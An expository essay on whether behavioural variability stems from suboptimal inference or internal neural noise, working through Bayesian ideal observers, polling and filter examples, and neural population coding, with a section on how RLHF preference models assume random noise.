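# Suboptimal inference versus internal noise as the source of behavioral variability

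## What behavioral variability is and where it could come from

When a monkey tracks a black dot moving across a white background, its eyes take a somewhat different path on each trial, even if the dot moves in exactly the same way. Such differences between a subject's responses on trials that the experimenter treats as the same are called behavioral variability. People show it too. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Noise in Cognition* that people choosing between two gambles of similar expected value reverse their choice about a quarter of the time when they see the same pair again. The stakes and odds can appear as plain numbers, so these reversals have little to do with difficulty seeing the stimulus.

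The usual explanation for behavioral variability is random noise in the nervous system. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) proposed that the brain often applies a consistent calculation that does not fit the world, and that much of the variability comes from this misfit. Which explanation is correct affects how well anyone could ever predict behavior, because a better model can capture a consistent mistake but not a random one. It also affects computer systems that try to infer what people want from their behavior.

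### Models of the world and the ideal observer

Internal noise is randomness that arises inside the nervous system and varies from trial to trial. Beck and colleagues include noise in the sense organs, single neurons and muscle fibers, along with fluctuations in attention and motivation. External noise lies in the stimulus or the world. When someone judges which way a flock of birds is heading, for example, each bird strays a little from that direction, so even the best possible guess changes from one look to the next. Dim light has a similar effect because only a few photons reach the eye. External noise also includes features irrelevant to the task. In experiments where people guess how many dots flashed on a screen, researchers often vary the dots' size and position at random, and these features influence the guesses.

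A generative model is a description of how hidden states of the world produce what someone observes. Take a gardener who glimpses an animal at dusk and wonders whether it is a cat or a fox. Suppose that four in five animals in this garden are cats and the rest foxes, and that nine foxes in ten have a bushy tail but only one cat in ten does. Those figures are the generative model. The gardener sees a bushy tail. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

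p(state | observation) ∝ p(observation | state) × p(state)

The product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the fox and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the cat. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior, which are about 69% for the fox and 31% for the cat.

*The Brightness of Colour* defines an ideal observer as a theoretical model that performs a task as well as the available information permits. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* lists its three ingredients: a prior (how common each state is), a likelihood (how probable each observation is in each state) and a loss function (how bad each kind of mistake is). If both mistakes are equally bad, the ideal observer answers "fox" at every bushy tail and is wrong three times in ten. Its best answer also changes when the evidence changes, so neither error nor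 variability proves that anything has gone wrong in the observer's head.

If the gardener believes that only one animal in fifty is a fox, the same multiplication puts the probability of a fox at about 16%, and the gardener answers "cat" at every bushy tail. The gardener has reasoned correctly, and without any randomness, from a wrong model. This is one form of suboptimal inference, which means drawing conclusions by a fixed rule that either does not match the true generative model or only approximates the right calculation. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) apply this idea to addiction in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, arguing that behavior can be optimal given what a person believes about the world and still look like a failure of reasoning to someone who knows how the world really is.

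### Sensing, inference and selection

Errors can arise at three stages between stimulus and response. The gardener may misperceive the tail (sensing), weigh the tail wrongly against the rarity of foxes (inference), or conclude that the animal is probably a fox but still say "cat" (selection).

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) combines these stages in a single model of decisions based on several pieces of evidence. An error-free observer gives every option a score for each piece of evidence (the logarithm of that evidence's likelihood under that option), adds up the scores and chooses the option with the highest total. Sensory noise distorts the evidence before it is scored, so one misperception can shift the scores of several options together. Inference noise, or computational noise, is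 random error in the scores or in their addition. Sensory and inference noise both accumulate as evidence comes in. Selection noise affects only the final totals, and its size does not depend on the amount of evidence.

The common formula for selection noise is the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(i))

V(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all the options i, and β sets how random the choices are. At β = 0 every option is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In between, the probabilities depend on the differences in value. If two options differ by 1, the better one is chosen 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When V is the logarithm of the posterior and β = 1, people choose each option with a probability equal to its posterior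 probability of being right, so a gardener with the correct model would answer "fox" to 69% of bushy tails. Drugowitsch and colleagues add that, in choice data, the rule is indistinguishable from Gaussian noise added once to each option's final total.

Softmax errors are common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart, whereas slips of the finger should occur at the same rate whatever the options are. Choices between gambles suggest that slips are not the main cause of inconsistency. When one gamble is at least as good as the other on every comparison, people are rarely inconsistent. Sanborn and colleagues cite rates of about 2% and 5% from two studies, compared with the quarter they report for closely matched gambles.

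Researchers often cannot tell from behavior alone which stage of processing the variability came from. A subject who compares numbers of clicks and answers wrong may have misheard a click or lost count, and the choice looks the same either way.

### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

Apart from where an error arises, one can ask whether it comes back. Suppose a person judges the direction of a moving dot on six trials. The dot moves identically each time and the experimenter treats the trials as the same, but the background has one of three faint textures, A, B or C. These invented figures give the error of each response in degrees:

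| Texture on the trial | A | B | C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Deterministic error | +3 | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| Random error | −1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +3 |

A constant bias is easy to recognize because the average is off by two degrees and the responses do not vary. The rows for deterministic error and random error contain the same six numbers in a different order, so both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees. An experimenter who averages over textures will find the same variability in each and may well attribute both to noise. Sorting the trials by texture would reveal that A pushes the response three degrees to one side every time, but the experimenter would first have to suspect the texture. Otherwise, they would have to repeat whole trials exactly and check whether the errors return.

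*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives an everyday example. Someone usually prefers one restaurant but always avoids it on evenings when a former partner is walking in. A scientist who models the person's dinners without recording the former partner's whereabouts will see an unreliable preference and fit a "decision noise" parameter to it. Wang and Wilson stress that this parameter measures only what the model has failed to explain.

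The shape of the errors also doesn't help distinguish suboptimal inference from internal noise. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, simulated observers who searched a display for a target and whose calculations were flawed in one of four ways. They list noisy neurons, as well as incomplete knowledge of the task and badly weighted cues, as possible causes of such flaws. In every case the errors roughly followed a bell curve, sometimes with a nonzero average that an experimenter could easily mistake for a response bias. They also warn that a model that assumes perfect inference can fit an imperfect observer's data if the amount of sensory noise is a free parameter, because the fit raises the noise estimate to account for the mistakes.

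When a person responds differently to the same stimulus, the difference may still have an identifiable cause, such as their mood or what happened on the previous trial. Wang and Wilson therefore treat their estimate of random noise as an upper bound.

### The standard model and its rivals

Beck and colleagues criticized a simple model, versions of which they found across the literature, including in several of their own earlier papers. In the model, a subject has to tell two stimuli apart, such as dots drifting left and dots drifting right. A population of input neurons encodes the motion; in many versions these stand for neurons in MT, an area of the visual cortex that processes motion. The modeler adds noise to each neuron's response, often Poisson noise, for which the variance of the spike count equals its average. All the input neurons project to one decision unit, whose value determines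 the subject's response. Mathematical psychologists often use abstract "channels" in place of neurons, but the structure is the same.

In this model, noise is the only source of error. Without it, performance would be perfect, because the modeler has given the decision unit a suitable way of reading its inputs. On this view, behavioral variability measures neural noise, and neuroscientists have looked for the source of that noise. Candidates include random neurotransmitter release at synapses, drifts in attention, and chaotic activity in networks where excitation and inhibition nearly balance. The assumption also shapes other explanations, including many models of attention, which strengthen neurons' responses to a stimulus but leave the noise unchanged, as though the noise entered only after attention had acted. Much of psychology uses a similar model without the neurons, in which a response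 R is a fixed function of the stimulus S plus an independent random term, R = f(S) + ε.

Defenders of the standard account hold that behavior varies because neural activity varies. In their view, the brain interprets its own signals roughly correctly, and a subject with less noisy neurons would make fewer mistakes.

Beck and colleagues reply that in complex tasks most of the variability comes from suboptimal inference and that internal noise adds little. A fixed rule cannot by itself produce different responses to inputs that are identical down to every photon and receptor, so their account still needs something that varies. They claim that a bad rule magnifies small variations that a good rule would handle well, as when a politician gives two polls equal weight although one questioned nine times as many people. They expect people to come close to the ideal in simple tasks, such as detecting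 a few photons in a dark room. They also allow that internal noise may matter as much as bad inference in insects, which have few neurons, or in an animal that benefits from confusing a predator.

A third view places the noise in inference itself. Drugowitsch and colleagues concluded from experiments with sequences of cards that errors of inference caused most of the suboptimal choices, and that about two-thirds of this suboptimality was random. They agree with Beck and colleagues that the errors arise during inference, but differ on whether the same evidence would lead to the same mistake again.

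Sanborn and colleagues accept that the noise is in the computation but doubt that it is a defect. They argue that exact probabilistic reasoning requires too much computation for any brain, so the brain draws a limited number of random samples from the possible hypotheses and works with those. This makes inference both approximate and random, which blurs the distinction between suboptimal inference and internal noise. Beck and colleagues had already considered sampling and thought that how much variability it adds to behavior depends largely on how many samples go into each decision.

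### What a preference learner has to assume

A preference learner is an algorithm that infers what a person wants from choices, actions or ratings. People's choices never fit any set of wants perfectly, so its designer needs some assumption about where the misfit comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method of training language models, people compare pairs of responses and an algorithm infers a reward, or score, for each response. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual formula. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

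P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(1) − r(2))))

where r is the reward. This is the softmax rule for two options. Designers normally fix β at one number for everybody and every question, and Horter and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating all departures from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise.

If the departures are random in this way, people still choose the better response in more than half of the comparisons, and enough data will show which one it is. But if people share a mistake, the worse response can come out ahead. Suppose that three out of four people prefer a response containing a fallacy, and would reject it if they thought longer. With β = 1, the formula assigns the fallacious response a reward about 1.1 higher than the sound one. Lowering β to 0.5 to account for people's unreliability doubles the gap to 2.2, and no positive β reverses it.

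The softmax rule also does not account for mistakes of inference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who followed the rule perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action and would err only in the final choice. On every account above, much of human error arises earlier, at the input neurons in the standard model and during inference in its rivals. For example, a gardener who thinks foxes are rare may put out food whenever a bushy-tailed animal appears, hoping to feed a cat. A preference learner that uses the true frequency of foxes and allows only for selection noise will infer that the gardener likes foxes, and will become more confident of this as the habit continues.

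## How a wrong model of the world makes behavior vary

Beck and colleagues use three examples, about opinion polls, striped patterns and handwritten digits, to show how a fixed but wrong rule can make behavior vary.

### Two polls and the wrong weights

A politician hires two companies to measure their approval rating. Every week, company A questions 900 people and company B questions 100, and each reports the percentage who approve. True approval stays at 60%, but the reports vary because the companies draw new random samples each week. For a sample of n people, the standard deviation of the reported share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 1.63 percentage points for company A and 4.90 for company B.

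If the politician gives A's report a weight of w and B's report the rest, the variance of the combined estimate, in squared percentage points, is

variance = w² × 2.67 + (1 − w)² × 24

The variance is smallest, at 2.40 (a standard deviation of 1.55 points), when w = 0.9, which is company A's share of all the people questioned. A politician who assumes that the companies question the same number of people will set w at 0.5, which raises the variance to 6.67 (a standard deviation of 2.58 points). In a week when A reports 61% and B reports 52%, the best weights give 60.1% and equal weights give 56.5%.

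The best weights would still leave 2.40 of the variance found under equal weights. The other 4.27, or 64% of the total, comes from the false assumption about sample sizes. None of it comes from added noise, since the politician's arithmetic is exact and the same two reports would always produce the same estimate. The companies questioned 1,000 people between them, but the politician's estimate is only as precise as a single poll of 360, and it would have been more precise if the politician had ignored company B.

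The polls stand for any two sources of evidence that differ in quality, such as sight and hearing when both indicate where an object is. People may misjudge that quality because they misjudge their own noise. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average orientation of an array of striped patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in early sensory encoding but overlook the later noise that arises when they combine the patterns. If so, both internal noise and a wrong model of that noise affect people's judgments.

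### Why the estimates have to be unbiased

Beck and colleagues say that a suboptimal strategy must produce more variable estimates than the optimal one if both are unbiased, meaning correct on average. Both of the politician's formulas are unbiased because their weights add up to one. A biased strategy can be less variable than the optimal one. Suppose the politician uses equal weights and then moves the result halfway toward 50%, out of a belief that approval ratings are never far from even. The standard deviation falls to 1.29 points, below the optimal 1.55, but the estimate now averages 55%.

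A wrong model can even remove all variability. The gardener who believes that only one animal in fifty is a fox always answers "cat", whether or not the tail is bushy. A gardener with the right model answers "fox" for nine foxes in ten and "cat" for the other, so their responses to foxes vary more but are correct much more often.

A wrong model whose input never varies produces only a constant bias. If company B's interviewers always push its figure up by four points and neither company has any sampling error, the reports are 60% and 64% every week, and equal weights always give 62%. For small variations in an input x, a fixed rule f produces a variance of roughly

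variance of f(x) ≈ (slope of f)² × variance of x

A wrong rule may have the wrong value at x, which causes bias, or too steep a slope, which causes extra variability. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* similarly separates bias from two kinds of variability: intrinsic noise and oversensitivity to particular observations. The paper links incorrect models of the world with bias, but an incorrect model can also cause oversensitivity, as it does to company B in the polling example.

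### A filter for the wrong stripes

Beck and colleagues' next example begins with noise inside the observer, whereas the variation in the polling example comes from outside. The task is to tell whether a small patch of blurred stripes tilts five degrees to one side or the other. A little random noise on each pixel represents noise in the eye's photoreceptors. Two simulated units each multiply every pixel by a weight and add up the results. The first unit's set of weights, or filter, is the best for these stripes, while the second's would be best for stripes with half the wavelength.

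Beck and colleagues scaled both filters so that the average response to one of the patches was 1, which again makes the comparison fair. They then presented that patch 100 times, with new pixel noise each time. The second unit's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large as the first unit's.

A picture with two pixels shows why. Suppose the signal adds 1 to the first pixel and nothing to the second, and both pixels are equally noisy. The best filter puts all its weight on the first pixel. A filter with weights of 0.02 and 1 puts almost all its weight on the second, so its response to the signal is only 0.02. Raising that response to 1 means multiplying both weights by 50, which also multiplies the noise from the second pixel by 50.

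With many pixels and equal, independent noise on each, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the filter and the best filter, each treated as a vector of weights. A factor of 54 means a cosine of about 0.019, so the second filter hardly responds to the stripes.

Beck and colleagues attribute "more than 98%" of the second unit's variability to the wrong filter. That figure is 53/54 of the standard deviation, whereas the 64% in the polling example is a share of the variance. Variance is the more usual measure because the variances of independent sources add up and their standard deviations do not. The wrong filter accounts for 1 − 1/54², or more than 99.9%, of the variance.

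This number depends on how well the filter fits, and Beck and colleagues chose one that fits badly. They also show that the loss of information rises steeply as the filter's wavelength departs from that of the stripes. Still, a filter whose cosine with the best one was 0.9 would raise the standard deviation by only 11%. The simulation shows that a wrong rule can greatly magnify noise, but it doesn't measure how wrong the brain's filters are.

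Because the noise arises in the photoreceptors, showing exactly the same picture again would not remove it. An experimenter who saw the responses vary could mistakenly blame a noisy brain, although a better filter would remove nearly all the variability.

### Errors without any internal noise

In the striped-pattern example, setting the pixel noise to zero would make both units perfectly consistent. Beck and colleagues use handwritten digits to show that a wrong rule can cause errors even when there is no internal noise to magnify.

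A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel. Tilting a handwritten 2 changes many pixels and so moves the point, and the points for all possible tilts form a curve. Tilting a 3 produces another curve. A perfect classifier would use the exact curves, but they bend and tangle in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a practical classifier may approximate each one with a straight line that touches it at a typical example.

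A made-up two-dimensional version shows what goes wrong. Let x be the tilt, and suppose that the 2s lie at a height of x² and the 3s at a height of x² + 3. The tangents to these curves at x = 0 are horizontal lines at heights of 0 and 3. A classifier that chooses the nearer line labels every upright 2 correctly. But a 2 with a tilt of 1.5 has a height of 2.25, which is 2.25 from the line for 2s and only 0.75 from the line for 3s, so the classifier labels it a 3. It mislabels every 2 with a tilt beyond about 1.22 in either direction.

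Neither the picture nor the classifier contains any noise. The tilted 2 lies exactly on the curve for 2s, and the classifier will make the same mistake every time it is shown that picture. But an experimenter who records only which digit was on the screen will find that the response to a 2 is sometimes "2" and sometimes "3". Beck and colleagues count tilt and size as external noise here.

"Not Noisy, Just Wrong" points out that engineers had long seen their own systems as limited more by algorithms than by noise. By 2012 most digital cameras had better optics than the human eye and more pixels than the eye has cones, yet people were still far better than software at recognizing images. Less camera noise would hardly have helped, because the software was limited by its algorithms.

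### Dividing the blame

The examples therefore involve three mechanisms: giving external variation the wrong weight, amplifying internal noise, and misclassifying noise-free inputs. The two obvious repairs affect these mechanisms differently.

| Example | What varies | Effect of removing internal noise | Effect of correcting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | The people in each sample | None, as there is none | Standard deviation falls from 2.58 to 1.55 points |
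| Stripes | Noise in the photoreceptors | All variability disappears | Standard deviation falls by a factor of 54 |
| Digits | Tilt and size | None, as there is none | All errors disappear |

For the stripes, either repair removes nearly all of the variability, because the noise and the filter's amplification multiply each other. Unlike for the digits, there is therefore no unique answer to how much of the variability is due to each. A defender of the standard account could blame 100% of it on noise with as much justification as Beck and colleagues have for blaming more than 99.9% on the filter. Their percentage is best understood as the share of the variability that a better rule would remove if the noise stayed the same.

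This difference matters for the paper's proposal that suboptimal inference explains why some sense organs are so poor. The eye's lens blurs the image so badly that the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz said he would have returned such an instrument to the optician. Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, is much less precise than sight, even though people who lose it can no longer move fluidly. Beck and colleagues suggest that the brain's models of visual scenes and of limbs are so crude that better sensors would improve performance little.

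That reasoning works if most errors are like those with the digits. If the brain instead amplifies sensory noise as the second filter does, even a small reduction in that noise would be very valuable, and poor sensors are harder to explain. Beck and colleagues recognize this problem, which is one reason they need the digits as well as the stripes.

### Why the brain has to approximate

The politician could correct the weights after calling each company once. Beck and colleagues argue that most of what brains do has no such remedy, for two reasons.

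First, nobody can write down the true generative model. Real cars differ in shape, size and configuration, and most people have never seen most of them. Recognizing a car would be easy if all pictures of cars were one standard picture plus noise. Someone who did not know that convertibles existed might think a roof was an essential part of a car, and would not know how to classify the first convertible they saw.

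The second reason is that even a known model can be too slow to use. In smell, for example, each odor is a combination of chemicals that activate receptors in the nose, and a scene with several odors is their sum, so the generative model is easy to state. Inferring the odors from the receptors' activity is much harder. Mammals have about a thousand types of receptor, and people can recognize tens of thousands of odors or more. If each odor is either present or absent, 10 odors allow 1,024 mixtures, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Beck and colleagues say that the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of odors that matter to the animal, and that most interesting inference problems have the same difficulty.

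Beck and colleagues conclude that the brain must approximate, that its approximations will usually be far from optimal, and that the share of variability they cause should grow with the complexity of the task. Alexandre Pouget, the last author of their paper, wrote in slides for a 2014 talk that "suboptimality dominates" because the generative model is too complex to know for most problems of interest.

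The last step does not follow from the others, because an unavoidable approximation may still reduce performance very little. The mathematical results about the difficulty of inference concern the worst case. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, even estimating a probability to within an error of less than 0.5 is NP-hard in belief networks, a common way of writing down generative models. This means that probably no method does it quickly in every case, although always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The same section adds that real problems often have structure that makes them easier, for example when many of the variables have no direct influence on each other.

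The approximation may also be random, as in the sampling that Sanborn and colleagues propose. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can quickly draw samples from some probability distributions even though it cannot calculate the probabilities efficiently. So the difficulty of exact inference is no reason to expect a fixed approximation rather than a random one. Wang and Wilson count suboptimal computation as random noise unless it is a fixed function of the stimulus.

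A more complex task usually takes more steps, and each step can add random error. As tasks get more complex, the share of variability caused by a wrong model will therefore grow only if that variability rises faster than the variability from this noise. Beck and colleagues expect it to, because they think noise mostly averages out across large numbers of neurons.

### Whether complex tasks suffer more

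To support their prediction, Beck and colleagues contrast the near-ideal detection of a few photons with object recognition, citing *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995). Two of that paper's authors served as observers and had to say whether a noisy picture contained a wedge, a cone, a cylinder or a pyramid. Each object could appear from eight viewpoints. The researchers measured the contrast at which the observers were right 79% of the time and compared it with the contrast a simulated ideal observer needed.

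The researchers express the result as efficiency, the squared ratio of the ideal contrast to the human contrast. This is the fraction of the available information that an ideal observer would need to do as well as the person. The politician with equal weights has an efficiency of 36%, and the unit with the wrong filter has an efficiency of about 0.03%. The two observers reached between 3% and 8%, depending on how the researchers drew the objects.

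Tjan and colleagues ruled out one kind of internal noise as the cause. They added varying amounts of noise to the screen and found that the signal energy E needed for recognition rose in a straight line with the noise level N:

E = k × (N + internal noise)

Internal noise of a fixed strength shifts this line without changing its slope, k. The observers' slopes were far steeper than the ideal observer's, and at the highest noise level the noise on the screen was much larger than any fixed internal noise. This suggests that people used the information badly, but internal noise that grew in proportion to the noise on the screen would also have made the line steeper. This method cannot distinguish such noise from a fixed but faulty rule.

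The same experiments count against the idea that complexity is what matters. The observers also did a simpler task, detecting whether any object was present. They were less efficient at detecting silhouettes than at recognizing them, both for large silhouettes (1.5% versus 4.5%) and for small ones (4.7% versus 7.8%). They were more efficient at detection only for line drawings (4.6% versus 2.7%).

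Tjan and colleagues also found that making a task harder could bring people closer to ideal performance. In the main experiment, every picture appeared at a fixed position, which the ideal observer used. When small silhouettes could instead appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice as much signal energy, but people needed no more than before, so human efficiency doubled. People seem to treat an object's exact position as unknown even when it never changes. This assumption is sensible in everyday life, but it was wrong in the main experiment, where the position was fixed.

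Another of their simulations shows that an approximation can lose little efficiency. The ideal observer adds up the evidence for all eight views of an object before choosing. The simulated observer instead chose the object with the single best-matching view, and its efficiency was still 95%.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* reports an efficiency of roughly 1% for identifying short words and above 20% for identifying a single feature, so most of the loss comes from combining features, as predicted. However, *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* reports an average efficiency near 80% when people had to locate a target in several kinds of noisy image, which is higher than when they only had to detect one at a known place. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014)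 showed people a picture of the prior so that they did not have to remember it. People performed below the optimum, but the complexity of the prior made little difference. In the best-fitting models, most of the variability came from noisy estimates of the prior and randomness in the decision process.

How well a person's model suits the task may therefore matter more than the task's complexity. Beck and colleagues apply this idea to monkeys tracking a moving dot with their eyes. An earlier study had traced 92% of the variability in these eye movements to errors in sensing the dot's speed, direction and timing, and very little to the control of the eye. Beck and colleagues find it odd that the brain's visual areas should be so much noisier than its motor areas. They suggest that neurons in MT are suited to motion in natural scenes and handle dots badly, whereas the eyeball is easy to control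 well because it can turn in only three ways.

A proposed test compares two moving stimuli that carry equal information about direction, one of which suits MT neurons better. If the sensory errors come from a poor model, they should account for a smaller share of the variability with the better-suited stimulus. If they come from internal noise, changing the stimulus should make little difference. Following a single dot is about as simple as a visual task can be, so complexity plays no part in this test.

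## Whether noise in neurons averages out

Single neurons are unreliable. A neuron that fires nine spikes on average in response to a pattern may fire six the first time and twelve the next. Beck and colleagues still expect this randomness to have little effect on behavior, because many neurons usually carry information about the same thing.

Suppose that each of n neurons estimates a line's tilt with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Averaging the estimates cancels much of the error, leaving a standard deviation of 10/√n degrees, which is 1 degree with 100 neurons and 0.1 degrees with 10,000. With enough neurons, independent noise of any size becomes negligible, but adding neurons would not correct a wrong rule for reading them.

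### A network that combines sight and sound

Beck and colleagues simulated a network that locates an object by sight and hearing. One population of input neurons encodes the object's position as seen and another its position as heard, and both connect to a population of output neurons. At each moment, an output neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, converts the sum into a probability of firing, and fires at random with that probability. This randomness is the internal noise, and it produces nearly Poisson spike counts like those in the standard model. The network's "behavior" is the position that best explains the output neurons' activity.

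The researchers plotted the variance of this response against the number of output neurons, which runs up to 1,000 in Pouget's 2014 slides. The plot has three curves:

- **The theoretical bound** is the lowest variance that any network could achieve with these inputs. It is a flat line, because the inputs stay the same when the output population grows.
- **The optimal wiring** gives sight and hearing the right weights. Its curve starts above the bound, because of the random firing, and falls toward it as neurons are added.
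- **The wrong wiring** gives too much weight to the less reliable sense. Its curve also falls, but it levels off well above the bound.

The polling example gives a rough idea of the numbers. The best possible variance there was 2.40, and equal weights raised it to 6.67. If random firing adds 240/n to both (an invented figure), the variances are:

| Output neurons | Theoretical bound | Right weights | Equal weights |
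|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 9.07 |
| 1,000 | 2.40 | 2.64 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 6.69 |

Adding neurons averages out random firing because the randomness in each neuron is independent. It doesn't reduce the error from weighting sight and sound wrongly, because every output neuron receives the same mixture of the two. In a large network, eliminating random firing would therefore hardly change behavior.

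The simulation is a good argument against the many models that rely on independent Poisson noise, but it is weaker evidence about brains. As with the striped patterns, the size of the effect depends on how wrong Beck and colleagues made the rule. They also counted all the variability in the input populations as external noise, but in an animal some of it would come from the sense organs and the neurons behind them. Above all, they made the output neurons' noise independent, but real neurons often vary together.

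### The variance of a whole population

The following formula, which Beck and colleagues use, takes shared noise into account. It gives the approximate variance of the best estimate of a stimulus s from the activity of n neurons:

variance ≈ 1 / (f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′)

- f is a list of the neurons' average responses to the stimulus. Each neuron's average, plotted against s, is its tuning curve.
- f′ is a list of the slopes of those curves. If tilting a line by one more degree raises a neuron's average from 20 spikes to 22, its slope is 2.
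- The raised T turns the column of slopes into a row, so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with n rows and n columns. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show how much each pair of neurons varies together when the stimulus stays the same.
- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix. It gives less weight to patterns of activity that are noisy.

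The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that Σ does not change with the stimulus. Its denominator is the linear Fisher information, so more information means less variance. For independent neurons, the information is the sum of each neuron's squared slope divided by its variance. If the neurons are also identical, this gives the 1/n rule again.

Correlations can reduce or increase the information. For example, two neurons with a variance of 1 and slopes of 1 both fire more as the tilt increases. If they are independent, the best estimate of the tilt has a variance of 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 0.75, because the neurons tend to be wrong in the same direction. But if one neuron's slope is −1, the same correlation lowers the variance to 0.25, because subtracting one response from the other cancels much of the shared noise.

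Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) show in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* that even a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can help estimate it. If its noise is correlated with that of a neuron that does respond, its activity reveals part of that neuron's error.

### Noise that looks like the stimulus

Neuroscientists long thought that positive correlations between neurons with similar tuning limit the information a population can carry, and that reducing correlations would increase it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, argued that only one kind has this effect, which they called differential correlation. It is proportional to the product of the slopes of the two neurons' tuning curves. Such noise changes the population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. If a line at 45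 degrees produces the activity that a line at 46 degrees normally produces, the error can't be detected from that activity.

In the formula, this means adding a term to the covariance matrix:

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Here Σ₀ is the rest of the noise and ε is the variance of the part that imitates the stimulus. If I₀ is the information the neurons would have without that part, the variance of the best estimate becomes

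variance = 1/I₀ + ε

If every neuron again has a slope of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 100, and ε is 1, the variance of the estimate is 2 with 100 neurons and 1.01 with 10,000. It cannot fall below 1. At 10,000 neurons, the shared noise accounts for about 99% of this variance, yet the correlation between any two neurons is only about 0.01.

The average size of the correlations doesn't determine whether there is a ceiling. Suppose that half the neurons have a slope of −1 instead, and the shared noise raises or lowers all the neurons' responses together. The correlation between any two is still about 0.01, but subtracting one half's total from the other's removes the shared noise. The variance is then 100/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

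Moreno-Bote and colleagues warned that differential correlations are probably very small and hidden among harmless ones. They recommended looking for the effect of these correlations on the information that a simple decoder can extract. Pouget's slides show the difficulty in a simulated visual cortex, where information leveled off although a plot of the correlations showed no sign of the cause.

The example also shows why Beck and colleagues object to a common explanation of how attention improves performance. Attention lowers the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean, and neuroscientists often link this to better performance. But halving the independent noise of all 10,000 neurons would only reduce the variance from 1.01 to 1.005. Beck and colleagues therefore expect a better model of the task to change mainly tuning curves and correlations. Recording one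 neuron at a time would miss the changes in correlations.

### Where shared noise comes from

Some noise doesn't average out because it comes from the neurons' input. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population. They inherit its noise along with its signal, and averaging over cortical neurons can't separate the two, however many there are.

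*Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2015) models how neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, extract a pattern's orientation from a noisy image. The model had no internal noise, and its neurons processed the image optimally. The population's information about orientation still leveled off as it grew, and the correlations between neurons resembled those measured in experiments. The model also matched how well subjects discriminate orientations.

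This result complicates the case for suboptimal inference that Pouget had helped make three years earlier. If optimal processing of a noisy image is enough to reproduce both the neural data and the behavior, a limit on information is not evidence that the brain uses a wrong rule. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that bad wiring and internal fluctuations shared by many neurons could each lower the limit further. They predicted that these two causes would affect the correlations differently, so large recordings could in principle distinguish them.

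The main gap in the averaging argument is that it leaves out internal fluctuations shared across neurons. Changes in attention and motivation, for example, can affect millions of neurons together. Beck and colleagues' simulation contained no such noise, so it shows only that independent firing noise matters little in large networks, not that internal noise in general matters little.

Pouget used shared variation to explain Weber's law, the finding that people's errors grow in proportion to the quantity they are judging. If someone's estimates of 10 dots have a standard deviation of 2, their estimates of 40 dots will have a standard deviation of about 8. The usual explanation relies on Poisson noise in single neurons. Pouget instead imagined an observer who estimates the number of dots by adding up their light. If all the dots become brighter or dimmer together, quadrupling their number quadruples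 the standard deviation, as in Weber's law. If each dot's brightness varied independently, the standard deviation would only double, because it would grow with the square root of the number.

An observer can correct for overall contrast only by estimating it, and any error in that estimate again affects all the dots together. Pouget added that a poor approximation could make the contrast estimate vary greatly even when the contrast is constant. Weber's law is therefore compatible with external variation, suboptimal inference or both, and does not require noisy neurons.

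### What neurons encode and what the animal can do

If noise in sensory neurons limits behavior, an animal should perform about as well as the best possible reading of those neurons. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, tested this in mice by recording up to 50,000 neurons at once. They used linear regression to estimate the orientation of a striped pattern from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. This method could reliably detect differences as small as 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas. It distinguished 45 degrees from 46 on 95% of test trials.

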